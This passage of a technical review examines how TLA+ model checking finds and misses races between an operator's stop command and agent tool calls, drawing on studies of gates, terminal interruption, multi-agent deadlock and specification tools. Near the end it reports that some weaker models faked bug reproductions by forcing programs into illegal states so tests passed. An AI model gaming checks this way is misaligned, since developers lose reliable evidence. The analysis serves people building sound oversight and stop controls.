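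According to Khan, this fault can show up only when a decision races a cancellation. In the price-change example, it could show up if one person approved Carla's email just as the operator pressed Stop. Khan found the fault with Loom, a tool that runs a small Rust program in every possible order of its threads' steps.

Khan doesn't explain how the race reaches the weakened check. The study says that a single lock covers each operation, in which case the approval and the cancellation must still happen one after the other, and the sequential comparison had already covered both orders. The test is still useful as a safeguard, because a later version of the gate might release the lock partway through a decision.

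Loom found no failures in three small two-thread tests of the gate without planted faults. When two decisions about the same held effect raced, exactly one released it. When a cancellation raced a late resubmission from the same run, the gate always enforced the cancellation.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, also study a stop, but with written proofs and executed tests rather than a model checker. Their tests withdrew an agent's authority after it had scheduled an effect. The effect still went through in two executions that only cancelled the task, and in one that recorded the withdrawal centrally without notifying the resource. In four executions with a fence at the resource, including one with a restart and one with an outdated process, the resource rejected the late effect. The results show why the fence has to be at the resource. They don't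 measure how often real agents leave such effects behind, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves.

### Interrupting a command that waits for an answer

An orchestrator may also need to interrupt a command when nobody has pressed Stop. Many command-line programs display a question before they act, and wait indefinitely if no one replies. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a tool that detects these waits from the operating system, interrupts the program and tells the agent what the question was. The paper also presents a model of how the interruptions interact with the agent's typing.

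The problem is hardest in a terminal that stays open between commands, because the agent can queue text before it sees a program's prompt. In one test, an agent started a database migration and queued `cd ..` to change folders afterwards. The script unexpectedly prompted for input. Terminus 2, an existing harness, delivered the queued text as the answer, and the script rebuilt the database. With RECEIPT, the harness held the text back and showed the agent the prompt, and the agent answered no.

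The TLA+ model has four participants:

- A sender types the agent's queued text.
- An observer watches the program and may interrupt it.
- The agent reads reports about what has happened.
- The program can wait for input, survive an interruption, or exit between any two steps.

Yang and colleagues defined seven forbidden orders of events and wrote a rule to prevent each one. The model checker TLC checked seven corresponding properties over 499 states. The protocol violated five of the properties without the rules and none with them. A separate program that explores the same states produced the same results.

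Tests with real processes and no language model then reproduced four of the forbidden orders when the researchers left out the matching rule.

| Forbidden order | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|
| Text meant for an interrupted program reaches the shell | The sender and observer share a lock, and the sender holds back further text until the agent has read the report |
| The observer interrupts a program before the sender delivers text that the agent has scheduled | The observer waits while more text is scheduled |
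| A report says that a program is waiting when it has already exited | The observer checks again just before it interrupts, which the model treats as one step |
| Queued text answers a question that the agent hasn't seen | The sender holds the text and shows the agent the question |

With the rules in place, all 17 tests of these four orders passed. Another 13 tests covered the remaining three rules. A second TLA+ model covered two of those three in more detail, using a program with four questions. The model's final version satisfied both invariants in all 114 reachable states.

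The first row of the table comes closest to a stop race. If an orchestrator handles Stop by killing the program in a shared terminal but leaves the agent's queued text in place, the shell receives that text and may run it as a new command that nobody intended. The stop handler therefore has to discard the queued text while holding the lock that the sender uses.

A sender that never delivered any text would also satisfy the safety properties, so Yang and colleagues also confirmed that the agent could still answer a live program, the observer could still interrupt one, and a new command could still run after a report. They concluded that this protocol needed a model checker because fixing one bad ordering can easily block a legitimate reply or interruption.

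The five violations occurred in a baseline without rules that the researchers built themselves, so they don't represent five bugs in existing software. The four orders that occurred with real processes are stronger evidence. Terminus 2 alone completed 17 of 25 tasks that contained an unexpected question, and with RECEIPT it completed all 25. A version that interrupted programs in the same way but gave the agent only a brief notice completed 20, so RECEIPT's report accounted for much of the benefit. Each version ran each task only once, with one older model.

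Other researchers have tested traces from a model on running software. Zheng and Zhang save each trace that TLC finds and replay it against a live implementation of the protocol. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses TLC to search sequences of up to 12 operations for possible flaws, then tries to reproduce them in real software kits. Both studies concern security, and neither checks a stop command. Replaying a trace is a sensible precaution because a model can allow an order of events that the program prevents.

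### An agent that finishes too early

When several agents work together, one can finish while the others still need it. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, May 2026) used model checking to find such faults before the agents ran. The study concerns deadlocks, in which every remaining agent waits for something that will never happen. It doesn't model a stop command.

In TraceFix, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of a task and designs a protocol for the agents. It first lists the agents, the locks they share and the channels on which they may send messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary program code and translates automatically into TLA+. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the trace and revises the steps. TLC checks that:

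- the agents never deadlock
- two agents never hold the same lock at once
- no agent finishes while it still holds a lock
- no messages are left unread when all the agents have finished.

One task was to produce a long survey paper with seven agents, six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock in the first design, with a trace of 97 steps:

1. Four researchers each ask a data analyst for figures. The analyst answers each of them once and then finishes.
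2. A reviewer sends the fourth researcher's section back for revision.
3. The fourth researcher asks the analyst for new figures and waits for a reply that will never come.
4. The reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's final approval.

The first repair let the analyst accept requests from any researcher in any order and keep working until every researcher was done. A second repair fixed the same kind of mistake in the reviewer, which had finished after a fixed number of approvals. TLC then explored 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

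A stop command could cause the same deadlock. If an operator cancelled only the analyst, the fourth researcher would wait as it does in the trace, and so would the reviewer and the editor. An orchestrator that lets people stop individual agents has to notify the others that no reply is coming.

In 30 of the benchmark's 48 tasks, the first design passed every check, and the others passed after one to four repairs. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In six of those, a central agent had finished too early, as the analyst did. In seven others, an agent had committed to waiting for one message before checking which messages had arrived. All nine tasks that used only locks passed the first time, so the language model had much more trouble with messages than with locks.

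Real agents sometimes deadlocked even when given protocols that had passed the model checker. Xia and colleagues put each agent's verified steps in its prompt and ran the agents under a monitor. The monitor rejected messages on undeclared channels and attempts to use undeclared locks, but it didn't enforce the order of the steps. With GPT-5 mini, 38 of 432 runs (8.8 percent) ended in deadlock or livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress. The researchers attribute these failures to agents departing from the verified order.

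A stricter mediator, which handled every lock and message for the agents, cut the rate of these failures to 4.5 percent. But only 45 percent of its runs met all their objectives, compared with 82 percent under the looser monitor, because the mediator couldn't adapt when an ordinary tool failed.

The repairs still helped. On 15 tasks under the same monitor, earlier designs that had failed TLC got stuck in 42 of 135 runs, while designs that had passed got stuck in 19. Testing can also miss a known deadlock. In one of the failed designs, a developer agent could hold the lock on the code while waiting for the build server, as another agent held the build server and waited for the code. None of the nine test runs with that design got stuck.

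For a stop command, the remaining failures are a reason to enforce the order in the orchestrator's own code. A prompt instruction to check the halt flag before every call could fail as the instructions in TraceFix did, even if TLC had verified those steps.

### Effects in the wrong order

Parallel calls can also take effect in the wrong order even when every agent follows its instructions. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models this fault, called tool-effect reordering, and several others that arise when agents share data, though the paper isn't about stop commands. In its smallest example of reordering, TLC shows in only three states how the runtime can commit two writes in the opposite order from the one in which the agent issued them.

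Khan then reproduced the fault in LangGraph's standard component for running tool calls, which starts all the calls in a reply at once. He gave models a task with five tools that had to run in sequence, from creating a database to opening it to live traffic. The tools were simulations with different delays. GPT-4o mini requested several calls together in all 30 trials, and in 22 of them the effects came in the wrong order. In some cases, the harness opened the database to traffic before creating it. Llama 3.2 combined calls in only three of 30 trials, two of which produced effects in the wrong order, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never combined them.

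LangGraph returns the results in the order of the original requests, so the conversation looks correct even when the effects are not. Khan's repair gives up parallel execution and runs the calls one at a time, which removed the fault from all 33 combined replies.

Reordering can make a stop more damaging. In the price-change example, the database update might commit before any emails go out. If the operator then pressed Stop and the orchestrator correctly cancelled the emails, the database would wrongly list all three customers as notified. Running the calls in order would prevent this and let the orchestrator check the halt flag between calls.

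Khan assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, which real models don't. The reordering result doesn't depend on this assumption, because it concerns calls that the model has already requested. The assumption does matter for another fault Khan examines, in which an agent acts on data that has changed since the agent read it. Detecting the outdated data doesn't prove that current data would have led to a different decision. When Khan replaced the outdated value in a controlled task, the decision changed in 150 of 200 trials. In a separate test, an editing agent whose work didn't depend on the value made the same decision in all 100 trials.

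## Which stop races does model checking miss?

A clean result from TLC means that no ordering in the model violates the invariant. A real orchestrator can still have a stop race if the model merges steps that a stop could separate, leaves out a way of starting calls, ignores delays, or contains too few calls to show the fault. TLC can also miss a race if the invariant describes the wrong thing or the program doesn't behave as the model does.

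### Two steps modelled as one

Khan's specification of SoundGate covers submissions, decisions, cancellations and closures at the gate. It has no step for a released effect reaching the outside world, so the model can't contain this order of events:

1. The mail tool submits Carla's email. The gate records it as released and answers "release".
2. The operating system pauses the tool's thread before it sends anything.
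3. The operator presses Stop. The gate cancels the run and confirms the cancellation, and the screen shows "stopped".
4. The thread resumes and sends the email.

The gate's fence holds throughout because it only has to refuse later submissions from a cancelled run, and the tool submitted nothing after the stop. Clause B4 of the contract for stop controls fails because Khan judges it at the commit point, which the email reaches only in the last step. This trace is an inference from the published description of the gate, and neither Khan nor TLC produced it.

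The published state counts fit that description. For three runs and three keys, adding a fifth position for effects that have already occurred would raise the total from 804,357 states to almost 7 million.

The missing step is short in TLA+. The simplified gate below leaves out approvals, and its `Cancel` step includes telling the operator.

```
Submit(c) ==
    /\ status[c] = "new"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] =
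                    IF cancelled THEN "refused" ELSE "released"]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<cancelled, late>>

Cancel ==
    /\ ~cancelled
    /\ cancelled' = TRUE
    /\ UNCHANGED <<status, late>>

Commit(c) ==
    /\ status[c] = "released"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![c] = "landed"]
    /\ late' = (late \/ cancelled)
    /\ UNCHANGED cancelled
```

Without `Commit`, no step ever changes `late`, so `NoLateEffect` holds but means nothing. With `Commit`, the invariant fails in three steps: `Submit`, `Cancel`, `Commit`.

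Khan concedes that the gate does not roll back "an effect already released and in flight at an external service", such as an approved payment waiting for the service's response. He calls the gate "an admission barrier, not a transaction manager", and leaves undoing effects to systems such as Atomix.

That answer is fair for the payment, which has already passed its commit point, but less convincing for Carla's email, which is still inside the tool when the operator reads "stopped". The false report could be prevented without a transaction or a way to undo effects. The tool could send the gate a message when it has finished with a released effect, and the gate could wait for these messages before it confirms a cancellation. SoundGate's protocol, as Khan describes it, has no such message, so the gate can't distinguish an email that has left the tool from one that hasn't. In the cancellation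 tests he describes, the tool submits its effect after the stop, so they test the fence but don't cover an effect that was released before the stop and is still inside the tool.

The same gap can lose an email. If the gate saves a release to disk and crashes before it replies, the tool receives no permission and sends nothing. After the restart, the gate rejects the retry as a duplicate. Khan correctly points out that this never causes a second release, but Carla gets no email, and the log still lists hers as released.

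Designers of agent software are still working out how to model this boundary. In *Review request*, Farokhi (2026) asked the TLA+ mailing list how best to separate the moment when a program saves an event from the moment when an outside effect becomes irrevocable. Farokhi is building a recovery system for long-running agents and doesn't regard its 321 automated tests as proof that it handles crashes correctly.

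Some calls also have more than one commit point. A payment service may first reserve the money and then collect it in a second request. If a stop arrives between the two requests, the customer's money stays reserved. A model with a single `Commit` step doesn't include this state. Khan recommends giving each phase its own key at the gate.

Other published models omit work in progress too. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a method processors use to keep cached data consistent, so that agents can share documents without resending them at every step. Processor designers use transient states for operations that have begun but still await confirmation. Parakhin leaves these out and accepts that the analysis therefore covers only moments when nothing is in transit. A stop model with the same omission couldn't represent a worker that hasn't yet received the stop signal.

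Merging steps is sometimes sensible because it reduces the number of states. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to write TLA+ specifications from source code. For a study of outdated reads in a database, the tool can replace a whole leader election with one step. Any violation in the smaller model also occurs in the full one, but the smaller model may miss some of the full model's violations. In a model of a stop command, two steps should stay separate if the stop could arrive between them and change the outcome.

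### A way of starting calls that the model omits

TLC found a six-step failure after retries were added to the repaired stop specification. Without that addition, it would have kept reporting success whatever the real retry code did. TLC also misses stop races if the specification leaves out the events that cause them, such as a queue delivering a job again, someone clicking an approval after the stop, or the stop never reaching a helper agent. SoundGate's model likewise has no step for a tool that bypasses the gate.

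Such omissions are common, according to Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations*. Its example is Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Raft's TLA+ specification covers the core protocol but not everything a working system needs. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in saying this.

Cheng and colleagues found a bug of this kind in SONiC, an operating system for network switches. One module notified every dependent component when it set up a group of devices but none when it shut the group down, so they kept relying on a group that no longer existed. The project had no test for the shutdown path. An orchestrator could have the same bug if it registers helper agents when a run starts but doesn't notify them when the run stops.

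A model written from SONiC's design might have included the missing notification, because the designers presumably intended it. Specula worked from the code, so its model omitted the notification too, and TLC could find the fault. A programmer can start checking an orchestrator's specification by listing every place in the code that can start a tool or send a request to the language model, then confirming that each has a matching step in the specification.

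### Too few calls, retries or runs

One call is enough to show the late effects in the original `StopRace` specification, because its calls don't affect one another. Other designs fail only with two. Suppose a programmer implements draining with a single `busy` bit instead of a count. Starting a call sets the bit, finishing one clears it, and the stop handler waits until it is clear. With one call this works. With two, it fails in six steps:

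1. Ada's email starts and sets `busy`.
2. Ben's email starts, and `busy` stays set.
3. Ada's email commits and clears `busy`.
4. The operator sets the halt flag.
5. The stop handler finds `busy` clear and acknowledges the stop.
6. Ben's email commits.

A model with only one run can miss a different fault. If a process has one halt flag for all its runs and clears it whenever a new run begins, starting a new run can let a stopped one continue. If the stopped run had an email waiting on a retry timer, the process would check the flag, see that it was clear, and send the email. The lock around the check and the dispatch would work correctly, but the flag would no longer show that the earlier run had been stopped. A model that allows only one retry also can't show a mistake that occurs when a harness finishes one round of attempts and begins another.

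Published searches can be very small. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a runtime that blocks an agent's actions if they break the current policy. TLC found no forbidden action in the paper's model, but it checked only 324 distinct states, to a depth of eight. The repaired stop specification, a teaching example with four calls, has 418 distinct states. Parakhin's search for three agents covered about 2,400 states.

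A model with few states can still reveal faults. The model of interrupted terminal commands had only 499 states and exposed five. Parakhin removed the step that marks other agents' copies as out of date and constructed a trace that broke the rule allowing only one writer at a time. The rule can therefore fail in the model, so the clean result isn't trivial. But a clean search of a few hundred states is weak evidence about a system with more agents, crashes or repeated stops.

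Many engineers expect small models to expose most design errors, which is called the small scope hypothesis. Specula's results partly support it. Model checking led to 200 of the 249 bugs that Cheng and colleagues report, and breadth-first search found 187 of those. The median trace had nine steps, and 90 percent had 18 or fewer. These figures are biased towards the hypothesis because a search with a time limit can report only the bugs it reaches. At least half of the traces were also longer than eight steps, although the number of steps depends on how finely a model divides the work.

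Some bugs, however, appear only after many steps or with several machines. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) describes a design for Microsoft's Azure DNS service in which an attempted optimisation introduced a bug that took 12 steps to appear. The DynamoDB bug took 35 steps, and one deadlock among TraceFix's agents took 97. One of the faults that Konnov and colleagues planted needed at least four machines.

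Starting with a small model is still good practice because short traces are easy to understand and each search is quick. For a stop command, the smallest useful model has two calls, two runs and more than one retry. It should also have more calls than workers so that some calls have to wait. A proof with an inductive invariant can then remove these size limits, but it covers only the steps in the specification.

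### An invariant about the flag instead of the effect

In the original `StopRace` specification, no call passes its check after the stop sets the flag. A programmer who used TLC to check only that rule would find no errors, even though Carla's email can still go out after the acknowledgement.

SoundGate's invariant has a similar limit because it covers only the gate's own records. Exposing the late email would therefore require adding both a `Commit` step to the model and an invariant about when effects occur.

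*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports two bugs of this kind. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems whose developers had written machine-checked proofs of the server code. IronFleet's servers detected repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. In an orchestrator, Carla could get the same email twice after an equivalent change.

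IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider this guarantee part of the property they had proved. They added a comment to make that clear. Two groups of experts had read the same property differently, which supports the researchers' wider point.

The other bug was in a sample program that came with Chapar. The program was meant to check that anyone who could see a new post could also see its photo. Instead of checking the photo, it checked that the post wasn't empty, and it did so inside a branch that ran only when the post said "Uploaded", so the check always passed.

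Fonseca and colleagues recommend breaking a program on purpose to test its specification. If verification still succeeds with an important feature disabled, the specification probably doesn't require that feature. The same test works on the repaired stop specification. Removing the flag check from `Start` makes `NoLateEffect` fail in four steps (`SetStop`, `Ack`, `Start`, `Commit`), so the invariant depends on that check. An invariant requiring only that the flag be set before the acknowledgement would still hold without the check.

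### No clock and no stale copies

A TLA+ specification has no clock by default. Any amount of time may pass between two steps, so a single search covers both fast and slow tools. But an untimed model can show only that a stop finishes eventually, not that it finishes within 35 seconds. To check a deadline, the author has to add a time variable and a step that advances it, which increases the number of states.

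Stale copies of the halt flag also need their own variable in the model. In `StopRace`, every worker reads `stop` directly and always gets the current value. If each worker instead reads a private copy, `seen`, which a separate `Refresh` step updates, the repaired design fails in four steps: the operator sets the flag, the stop handler finds nothing running and acknowledges, a worker reads its old copy and starts the email, and the email commits. To fix this, `Ack` could wait until every worker has refreshed its copy or until the longest permitted cache time has passed. Only a model with a clock can check the second repair. OpenAI's cached authorisations would need the same treatment.

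Model checking can correctly show that no agent breaks the policy it holds, even if an operator has already replaced that policy elsewhere. Sharma's runtime shows how this can happen. It confirms once per period that it holds the right policy, and the proposed period for healthcare is 60 seconds. If a network fault cuts the runtime off, it can continue under the old policy until the period ends, and then it halts. In Sharma's example, 5,000 agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, so together they would make about 8,300 in 60 seconds.

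A new policy may also arrive while the language model is writing an action. If the partly written action doesn't fit the new rules, the runtime keeps the old rules until the action is complete. Sharma's TLA+ model includes this delayed switch. The design target is to enforce a policy in less than one millisecond, not counting the time a new policy takes to arrive. Sharma hasn't yet measured the enforcement time on real hardware.

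*An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (Erdem, 2026) describes a stale message in the client library for etcd, a database that many distributed systems use for coordination. A program that holds a lease, which is a time-limited permission, can renew it regularly. The library keeps the replies to these renewals in a buffer. If the program revokes the lease and then reads the buffer, it can receive an earlier reply that shows time left on the lease.

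An orchestrator that used such a lease as permission to act could start a call after the revocation. A model in which the program reads the lease directly would miss this race. Erdem's specification included the buffer and a version number for each reply, and TLC found the fault after 55 states. The revocation had version 3 and the buffered reply had version 2, so a worker could detect the stale reply by comparing the numbers.

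### Code that differs from the model

Code can lose a stop command even when its design is correct. Cheng and colleagues found an example in a proposed change to libgomp, the library that GCC-compiled programs use to run work on several threads. The threads wait for one another at a barrier before the next round of work. The library stores the round number and several status flags, including one for a pending cancellation, in a single integer.

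When the barrier moved to the next round, the new code rebuilt that integer from the round number and restored only one of the flags. If a cancellation was pending, some threads stopped and others carried on. The developer confirmed the bug and fixed it. Model checking found this race between a cancellation and running work because the model followed the code closely. A model with separate variables for the round number and the cancellation would probably have missed it, because moving to the next round would have left the cancellation intact.

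The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found show where verified systems tend to fail. Two were in specifications and three were in verification tools. One of those tools could accept an incorrect program if the tool received a signal from the operating system. The remaining 11 were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other resources. The researchers also looked specifically for mistakes in the distributed protocols and found none in more than eight months of study.

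Of the 11 shim bugs, five involved communication, three involved files, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. In one bug, Verdi's recovery code took a temporary error in opening a saved file to mean that the file didn't exist, and continued without the data. A gate with the same fault could restart with no record of the runs that operators had cancelled. In another bug, a server ran out of stack memory when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Larger searches would not have found these bugs, because the proofs already covered the protocols but didn't describe files or memory accurately.

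Three research prototypes are a small sample, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere. Still, the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that verification worked for the parts it covered. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. In an orchestrator, that boundary includes the tool wrappers, the stored halt flag and the code that kills processes. If the model also describes what agents should do, the agents may not behave as it describes, as TraceFix's remaining deadlocks show.

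### Replaying a trace on the running program

One way to connect a model to its program is to make the program follow a counterexample trace. Zheng and Zhang checked five agent protocols against 11 security principles and found 33 violations among the 55 combinations. They turned traces into 42 tests of real software kits and reference servers, and report that these tests confirmed violations. They are withholding the full results while they disclose some of the findings to the developers.

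Their classification allows for false alarms. A violation may come from an unsupported assumption in the model, or from a protocol document with more than one reasonable reading. Some of the 33 violations concern principles that Zheng and Zhang chose and the protocol doesn't require, so the number isn't a count of software bugs.

Specula's results show how much replaying can matter. Of the violations that Cheng and colleagues tried to reproduce, 47.5 percent proved to be real bugs. Another 48.8 percent came from errors in the model or invariant, or had some other harmless explanation that the tool could support with evidence. Specula forces events into the order needed to reproduce a violation mainly by adding short pauses to a test or the program. A tester could replay the SoundGate trace this way by pausing the mail tool just after it receives "release", cancelling the run, and then letting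 the tool continue.

Replaying a trace can show that an alarm is false, but it can't reveal a step missing from the model. Until someone adds the `Commit` step to SoundGate's model, the model produces no trace with the late email, so there is nothing to replay.

### Checking recorded runs against the specification

Trace validation checks recorded runs of a program against the model. Programmers add log entries where the code performs a step in the model, then run the program. TLC checks whether the specification allows the recorded sequence. If the log contains `Start`, `Fail` and `Retry` but the specification has no `Retry`, the check fails at the third entry, which reveals the missing step.

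MongoDB (2025) reports mixed results from its engineers' attempts in 2020 to test whether two of its products matched their TLA+ specifications. Adding the log entries for these tests used to take a lot of manual work. Recording events from several threads is also difficult because the log may not list them in the order they happened. Specula records start and end times for each operation, and TLC searches for an order consistent with those times.

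This method covers only recorded runs, so a log with no retries can't show that the specification omits them. The log also has to record the steps that matter separately. If it records the gate's release but not when the email leaves, it will match SoundGate's model and the check will miss the gap.

A specification that allows too much can match recorded runs and still be wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw this when a language model repaired a specification of Kudu, a database. To make a recorded run fit, the language model let a server always overwrite the end of its log. The run then passed, but a delayed message could now delete committed data. Checking the repaired specification against an invariant exposed the mistake. The two checks work best together, because recorded runs reveal behaviour that the specification wrongly forbids, and invariants can reveal behaviour that it wrongly allows.

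### Specifications written by language models

Language models have made specifications much easier to write, but the results depend heavily on the model and the tools around it. In September 2025, *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues) tested models on writing specifications for real systems. The best models did well on a spinlock, one of the simplest kinds of lock, but poorly on large systems such as Raft.

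*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications with four prompting methods. With the best method, 56 of 650 attempts (8.6 percent) passed TLC. None passed with the other three, but some of those failures came from missing modules and directory conflicts, so the results may be due to the setup as much as to the models.

Passing TLC is also a weak test, since a specification with a trivial invariant passes easily. This is a problem when developers train a model by rewarding every pass. *TLA-Prover* (2026) guards against this by deliberately changing a specification and giving its top grade only if the invariants detect the changes.

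In July 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported much stronger results from comparing Specula with an ordinary coding agent on five systems. Conformance is the share of logged code actions that the specification reproduces without an error.

| Method | Conformance | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 as an ordinary coding agent | 70% | 2 |
| The same agent with standard TLA+ tools | 75% | 3 |
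| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 10 |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 0 |

Standard TLA+ tools made little difference. Cheng and colleagues attribute Specula's advantage to repeated correction, and the first specification did need repairs for all 48 systems they checked. A check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57, whereas some earlier specifications took experts months. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the researchers reported.

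A score of 100 percent doesn't prove that a specification matches the whole program. The score covers only logged actions, so a mismatch in an unlogged retry path wouldn't lower it. Several of the same researchers also built the benchmark. The bug counts are better evidence because Specula reproduced the bugs in the running code.

Weaker models may also fake a reproduction. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage, and in six cases the model made the test succeed by putting the program into an illegal state. Cheng and colleagues did not see this with Opus 4.8. Erdem's etcd result is also encouraging because the language model wrote the invariant, but Erdem describes it as a single case that a careful person could have caught.

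The choice of invariant still needs human attention. Specula cites the program's code or comments as evidence for about 87 percent of its invariants. If an orchestrator's code acknowledges every stop immediately, a tool that infers rules from that code might treat this as the intended behaviour. The people responsible for the stop command should therefore supply the rule that no effect may follow the acknowledgement. They should also supply the liveness requirement that a stop must eventually finish, because more than 99 percent of Specula's invariants were safety properties.
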